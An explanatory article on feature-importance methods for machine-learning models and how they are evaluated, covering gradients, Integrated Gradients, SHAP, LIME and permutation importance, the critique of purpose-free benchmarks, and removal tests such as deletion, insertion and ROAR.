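# Fixed benchmarks for feature-importance methods, and evaluation tied to a purpose

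## What do feature-importance methods do, and what are they used for?

Feature-importance methods give each input of a trained machine-learning model a number for its influence on the model's output. People use them because nobody can follow a thousand decision trees, or a neural network with millions of weights, from input to answer. For a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default, such a method might assign +0.30 to existing debt, −0.20 to income and 0.01 to postcode. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods in about a decade. They mostly compare them using fixed benchmarks, which are standard sets of data, models and scores that rank every method regardless of its intended use. Whether those rankings help a person with a particular task is disputed.

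Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns one number. For a classifier that scores several classes, this number is the score of the class being explained. Each input is a feature, such as a column in a table, a word, a pixel or a patch of pixels. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, define feature importance as "any quantitative assignment of importance or influence to each input feature" of a learned model. This definition covers scores for a whole model and scores for one prediction. An attribution $\phi_i$ is the number assigned to feature $i$, usually for one prediction.

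Most methods also need a value to stand in for an absent feature, because a model built for ten inputs cannot run on nine. This is called the baseline value, and a baseline input $x'$ contains one for every feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Other common choices are the average of the data, random noise, or a set of training examples to average over.

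Once there is a baseline, one can ask the attributions to add up. A method is complete if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

so that the attributions divide the whole gap between the actual output and the baseline output, with nothing left over. (With many baseline examples, their average output replaces $f(x')$.) Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when the output is a quantity in its own right, such as an insurance premium, and less when only the top label counts.

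### Six methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output along each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient on image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network gives a slope for every pixel. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large slope as one where a small change would most change the prediction. The gradient needs no baseline, but it reflects only how the function behaves close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it accounts for the entire rise.

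Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient extends a habit from linear models, where practitioners debug a prediction by looking at each coefficient times its input value. For a linear model, these products sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, so the method is complete with a baseline of zero. For curved functions, the products generally don't sum to this difference, and the method still assigns zero importance to a feature wherever the function is flat in that feature.

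Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at the input by an average of slopes on the way there:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at evenly spaced steps along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its input and baseline values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact attributions add up to the change in the model's output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ with baseline 0. The gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, but the output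 has risen by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that rise to $x$. A drawback of the method is that a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution, so a black pixel gets none under a black baseline, even if the model depends on its being black.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start with no feature known, so that the best guess is the model's average output. Reveal the features one at a time and note how much each one moves the expected output. The size of the move depends on the order, so repeat this for every order and average. Writing $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ for the set of all features, this gives

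$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. SHAP is complete relative to the average output. An exact computation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is impractical beyond about twenty features, so software samples the orders or uses the structure of particular models such as decision trees. Defining $v$ also requires choosing whether to fill in the unknown features from all the data or only from cases that match the known features. The two versions are the same when the features are independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

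Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The explanation is the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

LIME explains why a classifier labeled a document "atheism" by deleting random subsets of its words, running the classifier on each altered copy $z$, and weighting each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z)$. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from $z'$, the list of words present and absent. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the model to a few words, say six or ten, and their coefficients are the attributions, which need not add up to the classifier's output. Lundberg and Lee showed that the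 same regression returns Shapley values with one particular weighting and no penalty, but not with LIME's own weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose heuristically.

Permutation importance scores a feature for the model as a whole. It goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who held that a variable is important if deleting it seriously harms the accuracy of prediction. Deleting it properly would mean building a new model, so one shuffles the feature's column among the rows of the data instead and watches the error grow:

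$$\phi_i = \text{error}(\text{data with column } i \text{ shuffled}) - \text{error}(\text{original data}).$$

The method takes little compute, works on any model and has no settings to tune, which according to Hancox-Li and Kumar helps explain why it has been used for so long. Unlike the other five methods, it requires the true outcomes as well as the model, because it measures loss of accuracy.

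### A worked example

For example, the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 at the input $(1, 5)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The gradient is $(3, 1)$, the two coefficients. Gradient times input gives $(3 \times 1,\ 1 \times 5) = (3, 5)$. Integrated Gradients also gives $(3, 5)$, because a linear model's slope is constant along the path and the features move by 1 and 5. For SHAP, we assume that both features average zero in the data, and we fill in unknown values independently of the known ones. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 3, and revealing $x_2$ then raises it to 8. In the other order, $x_2$ contributes 5 and $x_1$ contributes 3. The average is again $(3, 5)$, and the attributions sum to 8, as completeness requires. LIME also returns $(3, 5)$ if each feature is coded as present or set to zero and there is no penalty on the explanation's length.

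So the gradient ranks $x_1$ first and the other methods rank $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, but for different questions. Raising $x_1$ by one unit increases the output most, by 3 compared with 1 for $x_2$. But $x_2$ contributed more to the output being 8 rather than 0, since it supplied 5 of the 8. The gradient also depends on the unit of measurement. If $x_2$ is recorded in hundredths, its slope falls to 0.01, while the products don't change.

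The results of the complete methods depend on the baseline. If the baseline moves to $(1, 4)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 1)$, because the baseline output is now 7 and $x_2$ accounts for all of the remaining difference of 1. Permutation importance is computed over a dataset, so it has no value at the single point $(1, 5)$. If both features have a variance of 1 and the model fits the outcomes perfectly, shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by 18 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 2.

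The methods agree on $(3, 5)$ because the model is linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, where two methods differ. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because the smaller value determines the result. The Shapley rule assigns one half to each feature, because the output stays at 0 if only one of them changes from the baseline. Both methods are complete and use the same baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". Methods often contradict one another on real data too.

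### Five uses

The properties an attribution should have depend on the decision it is meant to inform, and five uses are common.

The first use is debugging. An engineer has a model that may be faulty and must decide what to repair, or whether to release it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as an enzyme. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Ribeiro and colleagues found a fault in their training data. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME traced predictions to words such as "Posting"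 and "Host", which came from message headers. On newly collected web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. Training on cleaned data lowered accuracy on the newsgroups to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. For debugging, the engineer needs attributions that accurately reflect the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour is absurd. If an odd attribution could as easily come from the method as from the model, she will spend time on faults that do not exist.

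An auditor who looks for spurious features, which are inputs the model relies on but should not, has a narrower task. She must decide whether to pass the model or send it back for retraining. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of checking whether the predicted probability of disease depends on a watermark on an X-ray. The auditor needs to know whether the output is sensitive to that one feature, which is close to a yes-or-no question, and does not need the total divided among all the others.

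Ribeiro and colleagues created a case of this kind by training a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but the same students answered the same questions about the same pictures both times, and no comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the shift may come from the second look.

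In recourse, the user is the person affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant who must decide what to change to get a different answer. Bilodeau and colleagues reduce her problem to whether raising or lowering a given feature would do more good. She therefore needs to know, for the features within her power, which direction to move each one and how far the output would move for a change she can manage. Suppose the worked example were her credit score, with a pass mark of 10, and one unit of either feature took her the same effort. Her score is 8. One more unit of $x_1$ would raise it to 11, but one more unit of $x_2$ would raise it only to 9. She would get the loan if she followed the gradient's ranking, which puts $x_1$ first, but not if she followed the ranking from the complete methods, which puts $x_2$ first. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for nonlinear models even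 the sign of a complete attribution can mislead her. Hancox-Li and Kumar add that a list of features an applicant cannot change may be useless to her but still useful to a data scientist working on the same model.

Experts who make decisions with a model's help are a fourth group. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor has to accept or overrule a model's prediction that a patient has flu. LIME shows her that sneezing and headache counted for flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and she can compare this with her medical knowledge. Sundararajan and colleagues propose something similar for retina specialists who grade diabetic eye disease. On one photograph, the attributions fell on the lesions and were positive around their edges and negative inside. Both examples illustrate a possible use, but neither measures whether doctors made better decisions. The expert needs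 an explanation of the individual case that she can check against her own knowledge and read while the patient waits, so hundreds of exact weights would not help her.

The last use is learning about the world from data. A scientist fits a model to observations and reads the attributions to decide which relationship to study or act on. For this purpose, being true of the model is not enough. Suppose two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with an average of zero, and the model happens to use only the first, $f = x_1$. At $(1, 1)$, SHAP gives $(1, 0)$ if unknown values are filled in from the whole dataset, and $(½, ½)$ if they are filled in consistently with the known values. The engineer wants $(1, 0)$, since the model ignores $x_2$. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome has good reason to prefer the even split. Sarpong and Commey match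 the two versions to the two purposes in much the same way.

A user who plans to intervene needs still more information. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that a patient eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A reader might decide to drop the rule and admit more patients. That decision relies on a causal conclusion, and Sarpong and Commey warn that no standard attribution method supports one without strong further assumptions about how the data arose.

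## What is the objection to fixed benchmarks and tasks without a purpose?

An engineer who debugs a model, an auditor and a refused borrower each need something different from an attribution. A test that ranks all methods once, for everybody, therefore needs a justification, and Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that researchers rarely give one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers call the properties of their methods "desirable" without saying to whom, for what purpose or for what kind of data.
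2. They support those properties with proofs and examples, and seldom with evidence from people who need the explanations.
3. People use feature-importance methods for different purposes, and a method that suits one purpose may not suit another.
4. A universal ranking therefore puts some goals and audiences ahead of others, without announcing it.
5. So researchers should use benchmarks "with extreme caution" or avoid them, and should test explanations on people who have real problems to solve.

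Completeness is Hancox-Li and Kumar's main example of a property that researchers present as desirable without further comment. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms, and supporters of SHAP often cite this uniqueness as a reason to use it. But this is a good reason only if one wants all the axioms, and game theorists themselves described some of them as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent". In a linear model with independent features, completeness comes naturally, because each attribution can equal the effect of moving that feature alone from its average to its actual value. When features interact, the attributions lose this meaning. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley rule gives each feature one half, but setting either feature alone to zero lowers the output by 1. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that completeness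 may suit some purposes, but they object when a proof obscures the fact that someone chose it.

Hancox-Li and Kumar also describe a three-step template for papers in the field. Researchers propose a new method, show by proof or experiment that it has certain properties, and then apply it to a dataset and check that the explanations "make sense". Some add a user study, often with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants might have to predict the model's output from an explanation without being told what the predictions are for. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite four papers for the template, including those that introduced SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The template doesn't fit these papers perfectly, since Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a real flaw in a chemistry model.

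Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on user studies to support the claim that purposes differ. One study found that SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another found that its explanations fitted human intuition well. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. But neither study ranked several methods for two purposes, and Hancox-Li and Kumar cite none that did. They say only that, without such studies, nobody can assume that the best method for informing non-technical people is also the best for debugging. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a universal ranking, but it does not prove that rankings would differ between purposes.

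A small example shows that they can. Take again the credit score $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with an applicant at $(1, 5)$ and a pass mark of 10. Suppose a benchmark ranks methods by how much the score falls when each method's top feature is set to zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score from 8 to 3, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 5. The benchmark therefore places SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which rank $x_2$ first, above the gradient, which ranks $x_1$ first. But the applicant gets her loan only if she follows the gradient's ranking, and someone who saw only the benchmark's ranking could not tell this.

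### How common is the problem?

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue from examples and do not count how many papers fit their description. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) later provided counts, although they cover explanation methods of all kinds. Of the papers it reviewed from 2014 to 2020, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few persuasive pictures. Another 22% included a study with human subjects, and 23% of those (about 5% of all the papers) used domain experts.

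Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper. According to the model, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with human validation much lower, at 0.7%, but its keyword search would miss papers that did not use the terms it associated with human studies.

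These counts support the complaint that researchers seldom test explanations on people. They give less support to the complaint that researchers never mention a purpose, because 76% of the papers in the 2026 survey demonstrated or at least discussed a concrete practical use. It seems more common for a paper to name a use without testing it than to name no use.

### Situated knowledge and the "view from nowhere"

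Hancox-Li and Kumar start from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how people's social position affects what they know. Its central idea is situated knowledge, which is knowledge that reflects the knower's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which is a frustrating obstacle to a thief and a source of security to its owner, and both are right. The contrasting ideal is the "view from nowhere", the title of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which here means knowledge that abstracts from every particular position. Feminist philosophers doubt that anyone can have such knowledge, and they suspect that people who claim it have not examined their own position.

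Hancox-Li and Kumar reject the relativist view that all perspectives are equally good, and hold that some accounts are "less false" than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence still has its usual role in testing a theory, but practical interests add the questions of whether the people who want to use the theory can understand it, whether it helps them solve their problem, and whether it answers the question they asked. A set of true statements can fail all three tests, just as a list of attributions can be true of a credit model and still be useless to an applicant. Hancox-Li and Kumar think that practical questions matter even more for explanations of models than in the natural sciences. Scientists also judge a hypothesis by how well it fits with existing theory, whereas much of the value of an explanation of a model lies in its use.

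Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, apply similar ideas to an audit. They trained a neural network on invented hiring data and ran SHAP on 120 applicants. On average, willingness to work night shifts and relevant experience had the largest attributions, while those for race and gender were close to zero. A technical team would probably clear the system, especially as race and gender also get small values when the training data contain no bias against them. Huang and colleagues argue that this verdict is unreliable, because recognising a bias takes social knowledge that technical experts rarely have on their own. Their case is about how people interpret one method's output, not how methods compare. It is still relevant to benchmarks, because an auditor cannot use a method's high score to decide which small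 attributions she can ignore.

### Judging explanations by their purpose

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) reaches much the same view without feminist philosophy. It starts from a general principle of rationality, that given an end, one ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. In this field the means are instruments such as LIME. To specify the end, one has to say what needs explaining (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). Buchholz argues that nobody can judge whether an instrument is suitable until the end has been specified. It would be odd to ask whether a hammer or a violin bow is better in general, because a hammer is the right tool for driving in a nail and a bow is the right one for practising a sonata.

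In his most useful case, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. This explanation is suitable if she wants to contest the decision, but it may not be if she wants to get a loan next year, because it ignores causal relationships outside the model. Changing jobs to earn more, for example, could also alter other facts that the model uses.

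Buchholz uses a similar case against an earlier account by the philosopher Zednik, who ties explanations to the needs of different stakeholders. An applicant interested in machine learning might want to know both why the bank refused her and how its system works inside. She is a single stakeholder, but the two topics need different explanations. A benchmark that names only its audience would therefore leave out something important, the topic to be explained.

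Buchholz's account is a limited argument against universal rankings. He allows that different ends can share some means, so one method could still be best for both debugging and auditing. He also doesn't say how to measure whether an instrument furthers an end, or how to choose among several that do, and both require some kind of test. Finally, he takes the ends as given, while Hancox-Li and Kumar ask who chose them.

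*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the belief that explanation methods are "purpose-free" among the misconceptions of explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops these methods. It asks that a method serve at least one purpose, and advises researchers to drop any technique for which they cannot imagine a helpful context. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that many popular methods are algorithms without any formal statement of the problem they are meant to solve, which leads to "circularity where the method defines the problem it solves". It proposes stating the purposes first, then deriving a formal criterion that a method must meet to serve them. Researchers can then check the criterion on synthetic data for which they know the correct explanation, so even this critique of purposeless methods supports a shared test.

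### Three separate claims

Hancox-Li and Kumar run together three claims that one can accept or reject separately: that benchmarks are fixed, that the tasks in them lack a goal, and that researchers should use benchmarks with extreme caution or avoid them. A test is fixed if everyone uses the same data and scores. It lacks a goal if nobody has said who would use the explanation and for what decision. A test can have either feature without the other:

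| | The test names a user and a decision | The test names neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone uses the same test** | A shared set of loan decisions, scored by how well explanations help a lawyer find discrimination | A ranking of methods by how far the output falls when features are removed |
| **Each paper uses its own test** | A trial of one tool in one hospital | Plausible pictures on a dataset of the authors' choice |

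The three-step template belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. It has no goal, but it isn't a fixed benchmark, because researchers pick their own data for each paper and judge for themselves whether the results make sense. Such papers might improve with a common test, but not by avoiding benchmarks.

The top left-hand corner shows how someone can agree that tests need a goal and still reject the advice to avoid benchmarks. A collection of real loan cases can be the same for everyone and still specify its user. Hancox-Li and Kumar could reply that even such tests might narrow research to a few directions if there were only a handful of them, which is an empirical question. They could also reply that a standard task leaves out the circumstances of real people, which is their criticism of an experiment by Hugh Chen and colleagues. The experiment tested two versions of SHAP by setting one feature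 of a loan applicant to its average and measuring how her predicted risk changed, although real applicants can seldom change one feature without changing others. This criticism is good, but a better benchmark could answer it by allowing only combinations of changes that an applicant could make.

Their advice is also unclear about whether to use benchmarks with extreme caution or avoid them altogether. Their conclusion leans towards avoidance, since it recommends "resisting the temptation to create benchmarks", but their argument supports caution much better than avoidance.

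### Did anyone want a universal benchmark?

Hancox-Li and Kumar cite two works as examples of the wish for a universal benchmark. One is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which divides evaluations of explanations into three levels, a division that *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still uses for feature attributions.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts perform a real task, or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of the explanations while the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This gives strong evidence because it tests the system's explanations on the task they are meant to help with, but it takes a lot of time and effort.

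In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people perform a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to give another answer. Lay people are cheaper and easier to find than experts, but researchers have to show that success at the simplified task carries over to the real one.

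A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher chooses a formal criterion for a good explanation, such as using few features, and computes a score. Most fixed benchmarks for feature-importance methods are of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the class of models or the measure in question. They also accept these scores when a method is at an early stage or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

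One passage does fit the charge against them. In discussing simplified tasks, they ask how to judge an explanation without a specific end-goal, and say that the evaluation should ideally "depend only on the quality of the explanation". This comes close to judging explanations apart from any purpose. But most of the paper supports tying evaluation to a purpose. They ask whether all applications have the same needs, and suggest that a clinician who must decide quickly at the bedside needs a different explanation from a scientist with days to study a model. They also want the evaluation to match the claim, so that a paper about a particular application tests its method in that application or a closely related task.

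Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly propose a large table with real-world tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well one method helped with one task, for example how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, an algorithm could look for factors that tasks have in common and predict which methods would suit a new task. To build the table, they call for open repositories of real tasks, linked to experts who have agreed to take part. The table would not produce a universal ranking, because a method could come first in one row and last in another. Citing Doshi-Velez and Kim as seekers of a universal benchmark is therefore mostly unfair. They wanted shared benchmarks for many different purposes, and they admitted that filling in the table would be expensive.

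### What can be said for common tests?

Hancox-Li and Kumar think that taking explanations out of context hides social factors that affect whether the explanations are useful, though they concede that it makes comparison easier. Comparability is the obvious defence of common tests. If every research group uses its own data and participants, a reader cannot tell whether one method beat another or just had an easier test, and a method's inventor can choose a setting that favours it.

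Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because tasks and users vary too much, and they ask researchers to state the task, the user and the measure of success. But they also want benchmarks for specific tasks. They argue that deep learning researchers could develop methods before theories because better predictions were a clear sign of progress, and that explanation research has no such sign. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* lists as an open problem what would serve as "the 'Imagenet' for XAI research". ImageNet is an image collection that was for years a standard test for image classifiers.

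Another defence applies even to tests that name no user. Whatever people want an explanation for, they usually need it to match what the model does, so researchers could test this faithfulness once for everyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that faithfulness is necessary in most cases. One possible exception is an explanation for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Another is a summary of a model's behaviour, which may give up some accuracy to be easier to use.

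They add that faithfulness is rarely enough. An attribution map may correctly highlight a lesion on a mammogram, but if the radiologist had already seen the lesion, the map doesn't help her diagnose it or decide what to do next. A fixed test of faithfulness could therefore rule out bad methods for almost everyone, but it could not pick the best of the remaining ones for a particular user.

Even ruling methods out takes care, because a method can be faithful to a model in more than one sense. In the credit example, the gradient describes the model exactly. It does badly on the benchmark only because removing features measures their contributions to the current score rather than slopes. A researcher who rejected the gradient for that reason would lose the method that the applicant needs.

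## What do tests that remove features measure?

The benchmark that placed the gradient last in the credit example is a removal test. It replaces features in order of attribution and measures how the model's output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes two removal tests, deletion and insertion, as the most popular measures of faithfulness. Both assume that if a method has found the features that matter, replacing them should change the output a lot. But the tester has to choose what to replace them with, and that choice can change which method scores best.

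### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two tests for image classifiers. Researchers had often judged an attribution map by whether it fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this measures agreement with people. A classifier might recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that marked the road would then lose points for being right. The deletion test needs only the model and the map:

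1. Record the model's probability for the class in question on the intact image.
2. Set the pixels with the highest attributions to zero and record the probability again.
3. Continue with the next pixels in the ranking until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area counts as good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest attributions first, so a large area counts as good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both tests to models that predict a quantity, such as a credit score.

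Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$ again, with zero as the baseline value. If $x_2$ is removed first, the output falls from 8 to 3 to 0, and the area under the curve is 3.5. If $x_1$ is removed first, the output falls from 8 to 5 to 0, and the area is 4.5. Gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first, so it scores better than the plain gradient on deletion. It also scores better on insertion, where restoring $x_2$ first gives an area of 4.5 instead of 3.5.

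On photographs from ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records which pixels are visible when the model's probability is high. RISE did better on both tests, scoring 0.108 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.122 for LIME, and 0.727 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.694. But RISE computes its attributions by darkening pixels to zero, which is also how the deletion test removes them.

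The two tests used different baselines. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because pasting pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier might classify an oval patch on a grey background as a balloon. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and the aim was "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Both choices are reasonable ways to get a clear signal from an image classifier, but the reasons for them concern how the scores behave, not what anybody wants to learn from the map.

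### Why retrain the model?

If a model fails on a photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may be unable to handle such an image because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate these explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network has learned to ignore average-coloured pixels, so if its accuracy on altered test images is still low, the removed pixels probably carried information that the remaining ones lack.

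Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs. A network with 76.68% accuracy on the intact photographs fell to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on. They also created artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, which made the worst ranking look good. Under ROAR, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

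They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, and trained five networks on each altered dataset. The gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared adds noise to the image 15 times, squares the gradients and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they kept only the most important pixels and retrained. The ImageNet results for both tests, with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to the plain gradient, were:

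| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after removing the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The methods rank differently in the right-hand column, where the test keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. VarGrad has the best score when its top pixels are removed and the worst when they are kept, and Integrated Gradients beats random only when they are kept. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) accepts the poor ROAR result for Integrated Gradients. It points out that the method satisfies completeness and still does badly, and concludes that the field needs benchmarks as well as axioms. Hooker and colleagues set the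 keeping test aside because it separated the methods less clearly. That is a reason to prefer ROAR as a measure, but it doesn't explain why the order changed.

### What does ROAR reward?

The shape of the removed region is probably part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. In the keeping test, scattered pixels do better because they preserve a rough picture of the entire scene.

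Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested how the shape of the removed region affects the score, using rankings that ignore the model. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 70.99% when they removed random single pixels, but 28.15% when they removed one random rectangle. They then blurred the attribution maps of several methods without using the model or the image. Such blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some improvements were small and the results for one method were inconclusive. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar effect on small images, where smoothing one method's maps brought its score level with those of the best methods.

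Even if every method produced equally compact regions, ROAR would still test new models rather than the one that the attributions describe. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the results depend more on which features are important in the dataset than on which features the original model uses. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, which uses only the first of the two measurements that are always equal. The attributions $(1, 0)$ are correct for this model. But if ROAR removes $x_1$, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attributions score no better than random ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. This helps to detect redundancy, but it doesn't show the engineer which of the two measurements her model uses.

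Song and colleagues give a sharper example, in which an image has two pixels and only the first determines the label. One attribution map marks whichever pixel each model relies on. Another marks the first pixel every time and gets a better ROAR score, although it reveals nothing about any particular model. An engineer looking for faults would want the map with the worse score, because it would show which models rely on the wrong pixel.

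*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes a bird-shaped region from every photograph of a bird, the outline of the hole may still reveal the bird. The method then gets a worse score because it located the bird precisely.

### The assumption behind ROAR's poor scores

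Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace the poor scores to an assumption they consider unrealistic (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026). ROAR relies on the remaining features containing almost no information about the label once the most important ones are removed. But an attribution describes what one model uses, and a model need not use everything informative in the data. Information can therefore remain after every feature the model relies on is removed, and a retrained network will learn to use it.

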